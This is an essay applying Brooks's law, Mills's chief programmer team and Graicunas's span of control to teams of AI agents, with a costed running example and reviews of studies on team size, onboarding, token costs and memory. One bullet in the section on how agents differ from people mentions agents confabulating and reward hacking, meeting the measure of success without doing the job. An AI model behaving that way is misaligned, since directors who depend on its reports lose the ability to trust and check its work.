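# Brooks's law, chief programmer teams and span of control applied to AI agent teams

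## The question and the three theories behind it

A researcher can now start eight or eight hundred AI agents on one project, and has to decide how many to use and how to organise them. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a shell or a search engine, until it has finished a task. Managers of human teams have faced the same decision for about a century, and three of their answers are still in wide use: Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later; the chief programmer team, which is organised around one expert programmer; and the span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. All three are claims about people, and it is an open question whether they hold for agents. Much of the evidence on agents dates from 2026.

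Some of that evidence favours very large teams. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, using about 6 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. That team took 28.7 hours and wrote a third as many tokens, but it also had the advantages of a newer model and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

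Smaller experiments are less encouraging. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave the same web-development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. Total tokens rose with team size across the whole range, so a single agent used the fewest, and the low point at eight does not show that eight is the best size. The measure also leaves out speed and software quality. The benefit of a team is mostly speed. In a robot-routing test in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents searched about twice as fast as one.

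How the agents work together can matter as much as how many there are. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system in which agents explored alternative ideas and a team checked each promising answer solved 78%. The exact figures are imprecise because there were so few problems (the last gap is about five problems), but the results still varied a lot for a single model.

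### Brooks, Mills and Graicunas

In 1964, Frederick Brooks became manager of Operating System/360, the software for a line of IBM mainframe computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. It came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) tried to explain why programming is so hard to manage, a question Tom Watson, IBM's head, had asked him. His answer, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification, was that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers take up the time of the people who teach them, someone has to divide the work again, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Brooks was attacking the habit of estimating in man-months, which assumes that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve.

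On a typical project of the late 1960s, the people writing code mostly had a few years' experience, because the best programmers had moved into management. Harlan Mills, also at IBM, wanted experts to program again. He argued that one expert should design and write the core of a program while everyone else supports that person. The name "chief programmer team" goes back at least to *OS/360 Chief Programmer Teams* (1969), an unpublished report by Mills. IBM ran the first major trial between 1969 and 1971, according to Baker in *Organizing for Structured Programming*.

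Brooks took up the proposal and compared the expert to a surgeon with a supporting staff. He liked it because it offered a solution to a problem with small teams of excellent people, which keep a design coherent but are slow. By his estimate, ten such people would have needed ten years to build Operating System/360, even if each did seven times the work of a mediocre programmer and having fewer people to talk to made the team another seven times as productive.

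Armies and companies had long kept the number of people under one superior small, but from experience rather than theory. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to explain why the number should be small. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, traces his explanation to a management bulletin of March 1933; the usual source is the reprint by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas claimed that a manager should directly lead at most five people, and probably only four, because the number of relationships to keep in mind grows far faster than the number of people. By his count, adding a fifth subordinate raises it from 44 to 100. He made an exception for subordinates who work almost independently of one another, which could cover much of what agents do.

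Brooks counted the ties between people on a project, and Graicunas counted much the same ties from the manager's point of view. Mills wanted a team that needed fewer of them.

### What an agent is and how a team starts

The model inside an agent only reads and writes text. A program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools. When the model writes a command, such as one to run a test, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

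A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge by the token, so token counts can be used to estimate cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At the latter price, the roughly 2 billion tokens that the 1,000 Fermat agents wrote would cost about $80,000, not counting the tokens they read.

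The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Apart from what the model learned in training, all the project information an agent uses has to fit in this window, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. On a long job the window fills up, and the harness has to drop or summarise older text, which loses details.

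The director is the human who sets the goals of a team of agents and answers for the result. Many teams also have a lead agent, or orchestrator, which splits the work, assigns it to other agents and combines what they return. Worker agents carry out tasks that the lead assigns or that they claim for themselves.

Starting a small team takes little setup. Users of Anthropic's coding tool turn the feature on in a settings file, and a lead agent can then hand tasks to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). The thousand-agent run needed more infrastructure. According to Martin, every agent had its own sandbox (a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access), its own branch of the shared code, and a connection to a database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. The earlier attempts had put all the agents on one machine. More than half of the 100-agent runs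 had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor time ran out, so hardware can limit team size independently of management.

The organisation, by contrast, was minimal. Under the prompt, one lead was to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers, who were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. That is a nominal span of control of 999, compared with Graicunas's limit of five. The team finished the proof, but a database held part of what a human manager would have had to remember, and a computer checked every step, so it would be rash to conclude that span of control no longer matters.

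### Where agents differ from people

Several differences could make the old theories fail:

- A director can copy an agent, pause it or roll it back to an earlier state. A copy of an agent that has already read the project starts with the reading done, whereas Brooks's newcomers each had to learn it afresh. Rolling back matters too. If adding ten agents was a mistake, the director can throw away their work and return to yesterday's version. The money and the hours are gone, but the mess is not permanent.
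- Agents read fast. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) credits them with grasping large bodies of information instantly. "Instantly" is generous, since reading costs tokens and fills the context window. Still, Brooks allowed a month for training in his worked example, and an agent gets through a long specification in minutes.
- They do not tire, and they can work for longer than people. An agent that waits uses no tokens, so a director has less reason than an employer to keep everyone busy.
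- They do not seek promotion. Graicunas put part of the blame for overlarge spans on ambition: subordinates want access to the top, and superiors want bigger departments. Agents have no careers to advance. (The director may still enjoy having a big fleet.)

Other differences could make things worse than they are with people:

- Agents forget between sessions. Lattimer and colleagues note that lessons from one task are often lost by the next, and that adding a memory system does not reliably cure this. People who have spent six months on a project are usually much better at it than they were in the first week. A team of agents may start every morning as a team of newcomers, unless someone has written down what it learned.
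- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten agents that agree are weaker evidence than ten people who agree. Agents also tend to go along with what they are told, even when it is wrong, and a lead agent's error can therefore pass straight through to its workers.
- Agents confabulate, meaning that they state invented things as fact, and they sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the job. Someone has to check for both.
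- They cooperate poorly as equals. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one treats another like a tool, with a defined input and output, and stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. That is a point in favour of something like Mills's team.

The good news about agents mostly concerns getting them started, and the bad news mostly concerns trusting what they produce. If that is right, agents shift the burden of a large team towards the director more than they remove it. Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, reports something similar from his own work with parallel coding agents. He writes that the coordination problem changes when fewer humans are involved: separate sessions can produce contradictory plans, which a human has to reconcile.

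*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an "AI-era Brooks's Law" for groups of people who each direct agents. The more one person's agents produce, the more everyone else has to integrate, so each added person creates more work for the others as the agents improve. The paper predicts, from a model rather than measurements, that five engineers with agents can match fifty without them. A person directing agents alone has no colleagues to burden, but the agents' output still has to fit together, and the agents don't reliably manage this themselves. In the experiments of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), agent teams that organised themselves ran into conflicting versions, communication overhead and waits for the slowest member.

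### A running example

Take a researcher who wants to reproduce a machine-learning paper and then run variations on it. The paper proposes a new way to train a small language model and reports a lower error than the standard method gives. Its authors released no code. The researcher, as director, wants to know whether the result is real and whether it survives changes such as a larger model, different data or another learning rate (the size of the steps the model takes in training). Suppose that one agent working alone would need 60 hours:

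| Stage | Agent-hours | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and write a specification | 2 | One agent |
| Write the code for data, model, training and evaluation | 12 | Four parts of 3 hours each, which must fit together |
| Match the paper's main result, fixing errors on the way | 4 | One agent, one step after another |
| Run 40 variations | 40 | 40 separate jobs of 1 hour each |
| Combine the results and write them up | 2 | One agent |

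The hours are assumed round numbers. The token rate is a rough estimate based on the thousand Fermat agents, which wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28,700 agent-hours, or roughly 70,000 per agent-hour. If an agent also reads ten tokens at full price for every one it writes, an agent-hour at Claude Fable 5.2 prices costs $8.40, with $2.80 for writing and $5.60 for reading. The whole job then costs about $500. This excludes the cost of the processors that train the models. The example also assumes there are enough processors to run every variation at once, which many researchers do not have.

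A new agent has to read 100,000 tokens of paper, specification and code before it can do useful work, and the director needs ten minutes to check the result of one variation.

With forty agents, the variations take about an hour instead of forty and cost nearly the same. The researcher directing them then has forty results to check, which takes six hours and forty minutes. Eight hundred agents would finish no sooner, because 760 would have nothing to do. The researcher could think up 760 more variations for them, but would then need almost seventeen eight-hour days to check all 800 results.

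## Brooks's law in human software teams

The forty variations in the running example are unusually easy to divide up because none depends on another. Brooks thought that managers planned entire software projects as if all the work were like this. He agreed that a project's cost rises with man-months, the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but he argued that its progress does not, because most software work is hard to divide.

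### Four kinds of task

Brooks sorted tasks by how adding workers affects the finishing date. Reaping wheat and picking cotton are at one extreme, because the workers don't need to talk and doubling their number halves the time. The other extreme is tasks whose steps must be done in order, so adding people doesn't shorten them. His example is pregnancy, which takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned." He thought debugging was often like this. In the running example, the four hours spent matching the paper's main result are also like this, because one error can hide the next.

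Other tasks can be divided only if the workers keep one another informed. Adding people still shortens the schedule, but less than proportionally. The four parts of the code in the running example are probably of this kind because they have to fit together. When every part of a task affects many others, the time spent communicating can grow faster than the labour saved, and beyond some team size each new person delays the finish. Brooks put large software systems in this last group.

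He argued this from experience and did not measure how much time his programmers spent talking. He did have a rule of thumb for schedules, which gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Coding is the part that managers find easiest to hand out, and by this rule even instant coding would save only a sixth of the schedule. (Amdahl's law is the general formula for limits of this sort.)

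### A late project, worked through

Brooks's main example is a job of twelve man-months. Three people have four months to do it, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one, and the manager insists on the original deadline.

If only the first quarter of the job was harder than expected, nine man-months of work remain, with two months to do them in. That calls for four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three. Brooks allows a month for training, which occupies both newcomers and one of the veterans. Only two people do planned work in the third month, so seven man-months remain at the end of it. The team now has five trained people and one month left, so it misses the date. It also has to redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that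 the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

That last step is the weakest. Without the newcomers, three people need three more months and finish at the end of month five. With the newcomers, if training is the only added work, five people finish the remaining seven man-months in 1.4 months, which is 4.4 months into the project. The newcomers therefore save more than two weeks, and the new division of work and the extra testing would have to add about three man-months to cancel that saving. Brooks gave no figure for either.

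The manager may instead decide that the whole estimate was half what it should have been. Then 18 man-months remain, and meeting the date takes nine people, six more than the project has. Brooks left this calculation to the reader, but he had no doubt that the enlarged team would deliver later than the original three. His figures don't support this. Three people would finish at the end of month eight. If one veteran spends a month training the six newcomers, 16 man-months remain, which nine people can complete before the end of month five. To finish later than the original three, the nine would have to spend more than 29 extra man-months on repartitioning, testing and communication, on a project whose corrected size was 24.

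In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), Steve McConnell, who writes about software estimation, called the assumed month of training absurdly conservative, arguing that three people cannot have done enough in two months for a newcomer to need a whole month to learn it. If training takes a week and nothing else goes wrong, the team of five finishes just inside the original four months.

### The three costs

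In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a summary written for the book's 1995 edition, Brooks listed three ways that adding people increases the total effort: repartitioning the work, training the newcomers, and communicating among more people.

Repartitioning adds work when a team changes. Someone has to draw new boundaries through tasks already under way, and anything that crosses a boundary may have to be redone. This extra work is probably the hardest of the three kinds to estimate, because it depends on how far the tasks have got and how neatly they divide.

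The work of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, because each has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, and they cannot split the learning. Brooks cited an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can absorb about 30% more people a year. At that rate a team needs more than two and a half years to double in size.

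Written documents do not remove this burden. In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, his 1995 reassessment, Brooks recalled perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another. In every case the new team started over, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some of the original people. He blamed the break-up of the old team. These are only a few cases from one manager's memory, but they suggest that veterans know things about a project that they have not managed to write down.

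A team trains each newcomer once, but its members have to keep communicating for as long as their parts of the work affect each other.

### Counting the pairs

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Brooks used this formula for communication effort when each part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part. Meetings of three or four people would increase the effort further.

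A simple model shows what the pairs can do to a team's output. Let each worker produce w when left alone, and let each pair cost c in lost work. The team's net output is then

nw − cn(n − 1)/2.

A worker who joins a team of n adds w and creates n new pairs, which together subtract cn. Hiring therefore brings a net gain as long as cn is less than w. If n is treated as continuous, the formula peaks where its slope is zero, at n = w/c + 1/2.

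Let w = 1 and c = 0.05. In a 40-hour week, this value of c corresponds to each pair talking for an hour, which uses two person-hours, or 5% of one person's week. Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, also deduct an hour a week from each simulated developer's time for every colleague that developer deals with.

| People | Pairs | Output lost to talk | Net output |
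|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 780 | 39 | 1 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 61.25 | Below zero |

Output peaks at 20.5 people, so teams of 20 and 21 produce the same amount. Adding people becomes poor value long before that, since going from 10 people to 20 doubles the wage bill but raises output by only about a third. At 40, each person spends 39 hours a week talking to colleagues and has one hour left for work. At 50, talking would take more hours than the working week contains, so the calculated output shows only that no such team could exist. The result is sensitive to c. If each conversation took half an hour, the peak would move to about 40 people and the best output would nearly double, to 20.5.

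All of this assumes that every pair must talk, that every pair needs the same amount of time, and that talking produces no output. The first assumption fails most often. Brooks did not think it was always true, since he saw the purpose of organisation as reducing the communication a team needs. If the 40 people are split into eight teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 80 pairs inside the teams and 28 among the leaders. That makes 108 pairs instead of 780, and net output rises from 1 to 34.6. This assumes, generously, that an hour a week between leaders is enough to pass on everything the other teams need to know. Fixed interfaces between the parts of a program can also reduce the number of pairs that must talk.

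Sending everything through one person cuts the count further, to 39 pairs, and the formula gives a net output of about 38. The team now spends little time communicating overall, but the person in the middle spends 39 hours a week talking.

### Late projects and added staff

The name "Brooks's law" is used for two claims. The narrow claim, which is the one Brooks wrote, covers only late projects that add staff. The broad claim is that large teams are inefficient, no matter when their members joined. Training and repartitioning mainly support the narrow claim, because a team that starts with ten people trains them and divides the work before it has had time to fall behind. Communication overhead supports the broad claim. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a project might absorb newcomers badly and still run well with a hundred people who were there from the start.

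Discussions of AI often merge the effect of team size with the effect of adding members to a late project. The web-development experiment by Wu, Liang and Hu, for example, is evidence about team size and does not show what would happen if a director added 20 agents to a late project.

Brooks thought the best treatment of the narrow claim was the 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics* by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, which simulates a medium-sized software project. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, an appendix to a later study that adapts their model, explains that they built it from interviews with project managers in five organisations and from published findings. It has more than 100 causal links. In the model, new staff work at half the rate of experienced staff, who lose time training them, and communication and low motivation reduce everyone's output. Researchers checked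 the model in five case studies at other organisations. It also reproduced familiar patterns such as the "90% syndrome", in which a project seems almost finished for much of its life.

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Adding them early was much safer, because newcomers set the work back at first and need weeks to make up for it. The extra cost is nearly built into the model, which assumes that newcomers start at half speed and take up the veterans' time. The finding about lateness is more informative, because the model could easily have produced the opposite result. In Abdel-Hamid's simulations in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, the rates at which people leave, arrive and learn raised a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

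At least one real project is a counterexample: it slipped halfway through, doubled its staff and still met its original schedule. Stutzke used it to test his simpler model, which Brooks also discussed in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*. One success is little evidence of how often adding staff works, but it is enough to refute the law as a universal statement. Stutzke left communication out of the model because he considered it a second-order effect. Brooks objected that neither model allowed for repartitioning the work, which in his experience was often far from trivial.

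Caulfield and colleagues' results were closer to Brooks's law. They simulated a 90-person-month project with eight developers, each of whom dealt with only some of the others. New hires took six months to become fully productive, and filling a post could take two months. The plan allowed about 12 months, but the simulated project took just over 24. When the manager decided in month eight to hire four more people, the project finished only slightly earlier, and hiring eight instead saved only one more month. Strictly, this contradicts the law, since the extra developers did not make the project later, but the distinction might not matter to a manager who had paid for 50% more developers.

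McConnell's more basic objection was that the "later" in Brooks's law has no clear baseline. In the typical case he described, a 12-month project is in trouble in month 11, so the manager adds two people and promises delivery in month 14. It ships in month 16, and the developers blame Brooks's law. But nobody knows when it would have shipped without the newcomers, and month 14 may never have been realistic. McConnell cited a survey in which the average business project overran its schedule by 120%.

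McConnell also argued that the law applies only to the final phase of a project, and that managers are bad at telling when they have reached it. A team that believes it is three weeks from the end may be six months from it, which is long enough for new people to become useful. McConnell offered no experiment of his own. He conceded that every project eventually reaches a point where adding staff does harm, but argued that this point comes later than most managers think.

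Supporters and critics of Brooks's law both cite the largest body of data, Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule in months is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months, so a job of 1,000 man-months should take 25 months with an average of 40 people. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of its cheapest schedule, however many people worked on it. Brooks took this as solid confirmation that people and months are not interchangeable. Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, used the same limit to argue against him, saying that a competent manager can shorten the schedule by up to about 25% by adding people and that Brooks's law merely describes bad management. They disagree less than they seem to, because Boehm's result concerns how many people to plan for, and hiring at the last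 minute can still be a bad idea even if a project can be planned to finish a quarter sooner.

Brooks knew that his law oversimplified. In 1995, after reviewing the work of Boehm, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, and Stutzke, he still called it the "best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning a first guess before any refinement. He thought it was useful for stopping managers from blindly adding people to a late project. That seems about right for human teams, as long as nobody uses the law to predict a project's completion date, which depends on how much work is left, how fast newcomers learn and how cleanly the work can be divided.

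### Large teams and output per head

Evidence for the broad claim includes Joel Aron's IBM data, which Brooks reported, on nine large systems with more than 25 programmers each. Programmers wrote 10,000 instructions per man-year when they and their parts of the system interacted very little, 5,000 when there was some interaction, and 1,500 when there was a lot. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, John Harr found that programmers wrote about 2,200 words of code per man-year on language translators but only 600 on control programs of similar size, which had bigger groups.

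Neither comparison isolates team size. Control programs are harder to write, and Brooks asked whether they needed more people because they were complicated or became complicated because more people worked on them. His original book also cited studies in which effort rose with the 1.5 power of a program's size, so that doubling the program took 2.8 times the effort. In 1995 he noted that Boehm's exponents were lower, between 1.05 and 1.2, which means that doubling the program takes 2.1 to 2.3 times the effort.

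Open-source software later gave researchers thousands of projects to compare, but they still disagreed about how team size affects productivity. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues for superlinear production, in which doubling the contributors more than doubles the output. Maximilien Ringelmann, by contrast, reported in 1913 that people each produce less in larger groups. The paper contrasts a study of popular projects, all with more than 50 active developers, with a random sample of 164 projects. Differences in size may account for much of the disagreement. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues that also found superlinear growth in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the advantage began to fade above ten people.

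Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) made the most careful attempt to settle this, in *Big Data = Big Insights?*. More than half of the GitHub projects that passed their first filters had two to four developers, so a simple random sample would have contained hardly any large teams. The researchers instead divided the projects into ten size bands, from 2 to 1,711 people, and sampled from each. The 201 projects they selected together had more than 100,000 developers and 3 million commits (recorded changes to the code). The researchers measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines and the complexity of the code, over periods of 42 weeks.

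Output per head fell with team size on all eight measures. Doubling the team was associated with a drop of 22% to 30%, after adjusting for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits made to other people's code. Without those adjustments, the coefficients imply a smaller drop of about 13% to 21%. Two of the measures suggested a best team size, 7 for one and 19 for the other, but these peaks disappeared after the adjustments.

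If output per head drops by 22% to 30% when a team doubles in size, the team still produces 40% to 56% more in total. That is well short of double, but in the pair model total output peaks at 20 people and then collapses. The real teams did better than the model because a smaller fraction of the possible pairs edited each other's code as teams grew, and above about 50 developers the number of colleagues whose code each person edited stopped rising. Editing someone's code is not the same as talking to them, but large open-source projects evidently do not need every pair to coordinate.

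Gote and colleagues counted anyone who contributed code during the period as a team member, even if they did so only once. In some open-source projects, a core team writes up to 90% of the code. When a project becomes popular, it attracts casual contributors, so average output per head can fall even if nobody has slowed down. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output, and the adjusted models explained about half. Because the data are observational, they cannot establish that adding people caused the drop in output per head.

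The study also does not test the narrow law, because it did not single out late projects. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) uses the study as a case for replication. It nevertheless summarises the study as concluding that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development, so the two claims get merged in research on humans too.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, went furthest in disputing Brooks's law. According to Caulfield and colleagues, he suggested that it breaks down completely in large distributed projects such as the Linux operating system. His "Linus's law", which he named after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, is that with enough people looking at a program, every bug will be obvious to someone. In *overcoming brooks law*, shlomif traces part of the argument to Gerald Weinberg's observation that output was far better in workplaces where programmers were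 not territorial about their code and encouraged others to look for bugs.

Linus's law can be true without refuting Brooks. A thousand users can look for bugs without talking to one another, so the search is much more like picking cotton than designing an operating system. Somebody still has to decide which fixes to accept and whether they fit together. Linux itself is missing from the data of Gote and colleagues, who could not process all of its commits. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* also reports a study in which projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and accepted occasional contributions from others. Such a team looks a good deal like the surgical team Brooks recommended in 1975.

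## What it costs to bring a new agent into a project

Unlike Brooks's newcomers, a new agent starts in seconds and takes up no veteran's time, but it has no information about the project until the relevant text is in its context window. The window empties when the session ends, so the next session may have to load the same text again.

### What a new agent has to read

An agent that joins the running example to try variations has to know the goal, which only the director can supply. An agent trying to get the lowest possible error will make different choices from one checking whether the paper's result is real. The newcomer also needs to know the code, which it can read for itself. Past decisions are harder to learn. If the paper was vague about its data and the first agents settled on one data set, the newcomer can see which one they chose, but it can only guess why unless they wrote down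 the reason. Failed attempts are even harder to learn about, because the finished code contains only what worked. Without a note that a high learning rate made training collapse, the newcomer may well spend an hour rediscovering this.

Some of what matters never gets written down. The researcher may have heard from a friend that the training run in the paper was restarted several times before it worked, and may not think to mention this to the agent. A human colleague would probably hear about it over lunch.

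The director has one big advantage over Brooks's managers, because one briefing can serve any number of agents, while the managers' training effort grew with every newcomer. Martin reports that the thousand Fermat agents started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and the 47 lemmas from the earlier project. The same briefing would have served ten agents. Most projects are harder to describe, though, because their goals are less exact than a theorem.

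Agents can also write some of the specification. An engineer at Anthropic built a system that needed a detailed specification from the user, then added a planner agent that expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full one. The engineer told the planner to avoid fine technical detail, since a mistake there would spread to everything the other agents built. But a planner cannot add what the director knows and has left out of the prompt. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic found that success depended on how well people understood their problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers.

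### The token bill

If the researcher starts 20 agents and each reads the 100,000 tokens of background, together they read 2 million tokens before any of them does useful work. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so this reading costs $16, on a job that costs about $500.

Duplicated reading matters less the more work each agent then does. Let B be the tokens of background and W the tokens that one task takes. A single agent doing n tasks in a row uses B + nW tokens, while n agents doing one task each use n(B + W). In the running example, an hour of work takes about 770,000 tokens, so 20 agents doing an hour each use only 12% more than one agent doing all the work. If each task took 42,500 tokens, the 20 agents would use three times as many as the single agent. These figures understate the single agent's use, because it would fill its context window long before the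 twentieth task and have to read some of the background again.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports a larger difference. In its tests, multi-agent set-ups typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and often took longer overall. Anthropic gives three causes: each agent needs its own copy of the context, agents message one another, and they summarise their results when they pass work on. Only the duplicated context counts as ramp-up, and Anthropic doesn't break down the increase by cause. By the formula above, duplication could explain the whole increase when tasks are short, but very little of it when they last an hour. In one Anthropic experiment with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

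An agent's background text keeps adding to the bill after the first reading, because the model re-reads all of it at every step. Through caching, providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed bugs, these discounted re-reads were still the largest cost in every phase of the work. If a re-read costs a tenth of the full price, a briefing used for 50 steps costs almost six times as much as reading it once, and the bill for 20 agents rises from $16 to about $94. Re-reads would cost about as much for a single agent taking the same thousand steps, so they are more a reason to write short briefings than to keep teams small.

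Caching also makes it cheap to copy an agent. If one agent reads the background and the director then makes 19 copies of that agent, the discounted price applies to the copies, and the initial reading costs about $2.30 for all 20 agents instead of $16. But the copies will share anything the first agent misunderstood.

A briefing rarely covers everything, so agents also explore. In the bug-fixing runs that *SWE-Pruner* (2026) analysed, reading files and directories took 76% of the tokens. Bai and colleagues found that setting up and exploring took 40% of an agent's steps, and that the most expensive runs kept reopening the same files. Part of this exploration is the search for the bug, which a veteran would have to do too, but an agent without notes must also find its way around the program again.

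### Instruction files

The usual remedy is an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. It typically describes how the code is laid out, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one.

These files help less than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones. Model-generated files made no significant difference to the success rate and raised costs by 20% to 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers did significantly better than generated ones, but their 2.4-point gain over having no file could easily be due to chance.

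The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The overviews of the code didn't help, since agents that had one took just as many steps to reach the files they needed to change.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result in 288 runs on three repositories. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 59% without one and 57% with one. Khatri examined the near misses and attributed them to a lack of skill rather than missing knowledge. In one case, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after the failure instead. The study was small, with only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

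One line in a file did seem to help, a warning that a compiler's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this rests on five tasks. An agent can easily find out how the code is laid out, but not how slow the tests are. This suggests that directors should write down what the code doesn't show and leave out descriptions of its layout. Both studies used separate tasks and judged success by tests, so they are weak evidence about long research projects, where more of the knowledge is known only to the director.

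### Long contexts and lost lessons

Giving every newcomer everything also has a drawback, because models become less reliable as their context grows. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept 15 office-style tasks the same and increased the amount of information the agent had to look through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time with 8,000 tokens of information and 45% with 96,000, roughly the size of the briefing in the running example. With more to read, agents forgot instructions, explored too little and altered facts. Tools that clear out old material improved the results substantially. The models tested date from around the start of 2026.

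However, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that trimming the context made agents worse, and it attributes their decline to the number of steps they take. If that is right, a new agent has an advantage over one that has already taken many steps, even when both have read the same amount.

Instead of being briefed, agents can learn from their own work. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. They compared each agent with a copy that started every problem afresh. On their scale, 0% means that experience made no difference and 100% means that it raised the agent to the best possible score.

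The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window and no special memory, scored 25%. With GPT-5.4, the same full-history setup scored 20%. One memory system matched that score, and another, which kept a written playbook, scored 9% at more than three times the cost. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Experience barely helped on the software tasks.

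Storing more does not fix this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its stored notes. The notes helped at first, but as they piled up, the model did worse than it would have with none. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found that simple memory systems did worse when they stored failed attempts unfiltered. Failed attempts are among the things a newcomer most needs to know about, so they probably have to be stored with an explanation of what went wrong.

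More selective methods look better. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested each proposed lesson before storing it and showed it only to agents doing the same kind of task. This worked better than having no memory, while a single memory for all tasks worked slightly worse than none. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), lessons from failures on easy tasks raised an agent's success rate on harder ones from 41% to 51%. Agents can evidently learn on the job, but a director can't yet rely on it.

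### Handing over

Most teams rely on notes to brief new agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini ran 16 agents for nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, with every session starting in an empty container. Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date, and when stuck on a bug they often kept a list of approaches that had failed. The agents read 2 billion tokens, about a million per session, and wrote 140 million. Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback that let a newly started agent work out what to do without asking.

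A long session can also end in a handover, where the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. With compaction, the same agent instead continues from a summary of its earlier text. The need for handovers can change with a new model. The Anthropic engineer who built the planner found them essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as its window filled, but dropped them when Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this.

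*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes two newer ways to give an agent the context it needs. In Intent, a system for running many agents, an agent near the end of its useful life briefs its replacement directly before signing off. At Sentry, a software company, an agent checks whether anyone has already worked on a task and fetches the transcripts before it starts. Intent's developers also found that code reviewers that had not seen the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option the original agent had missed.

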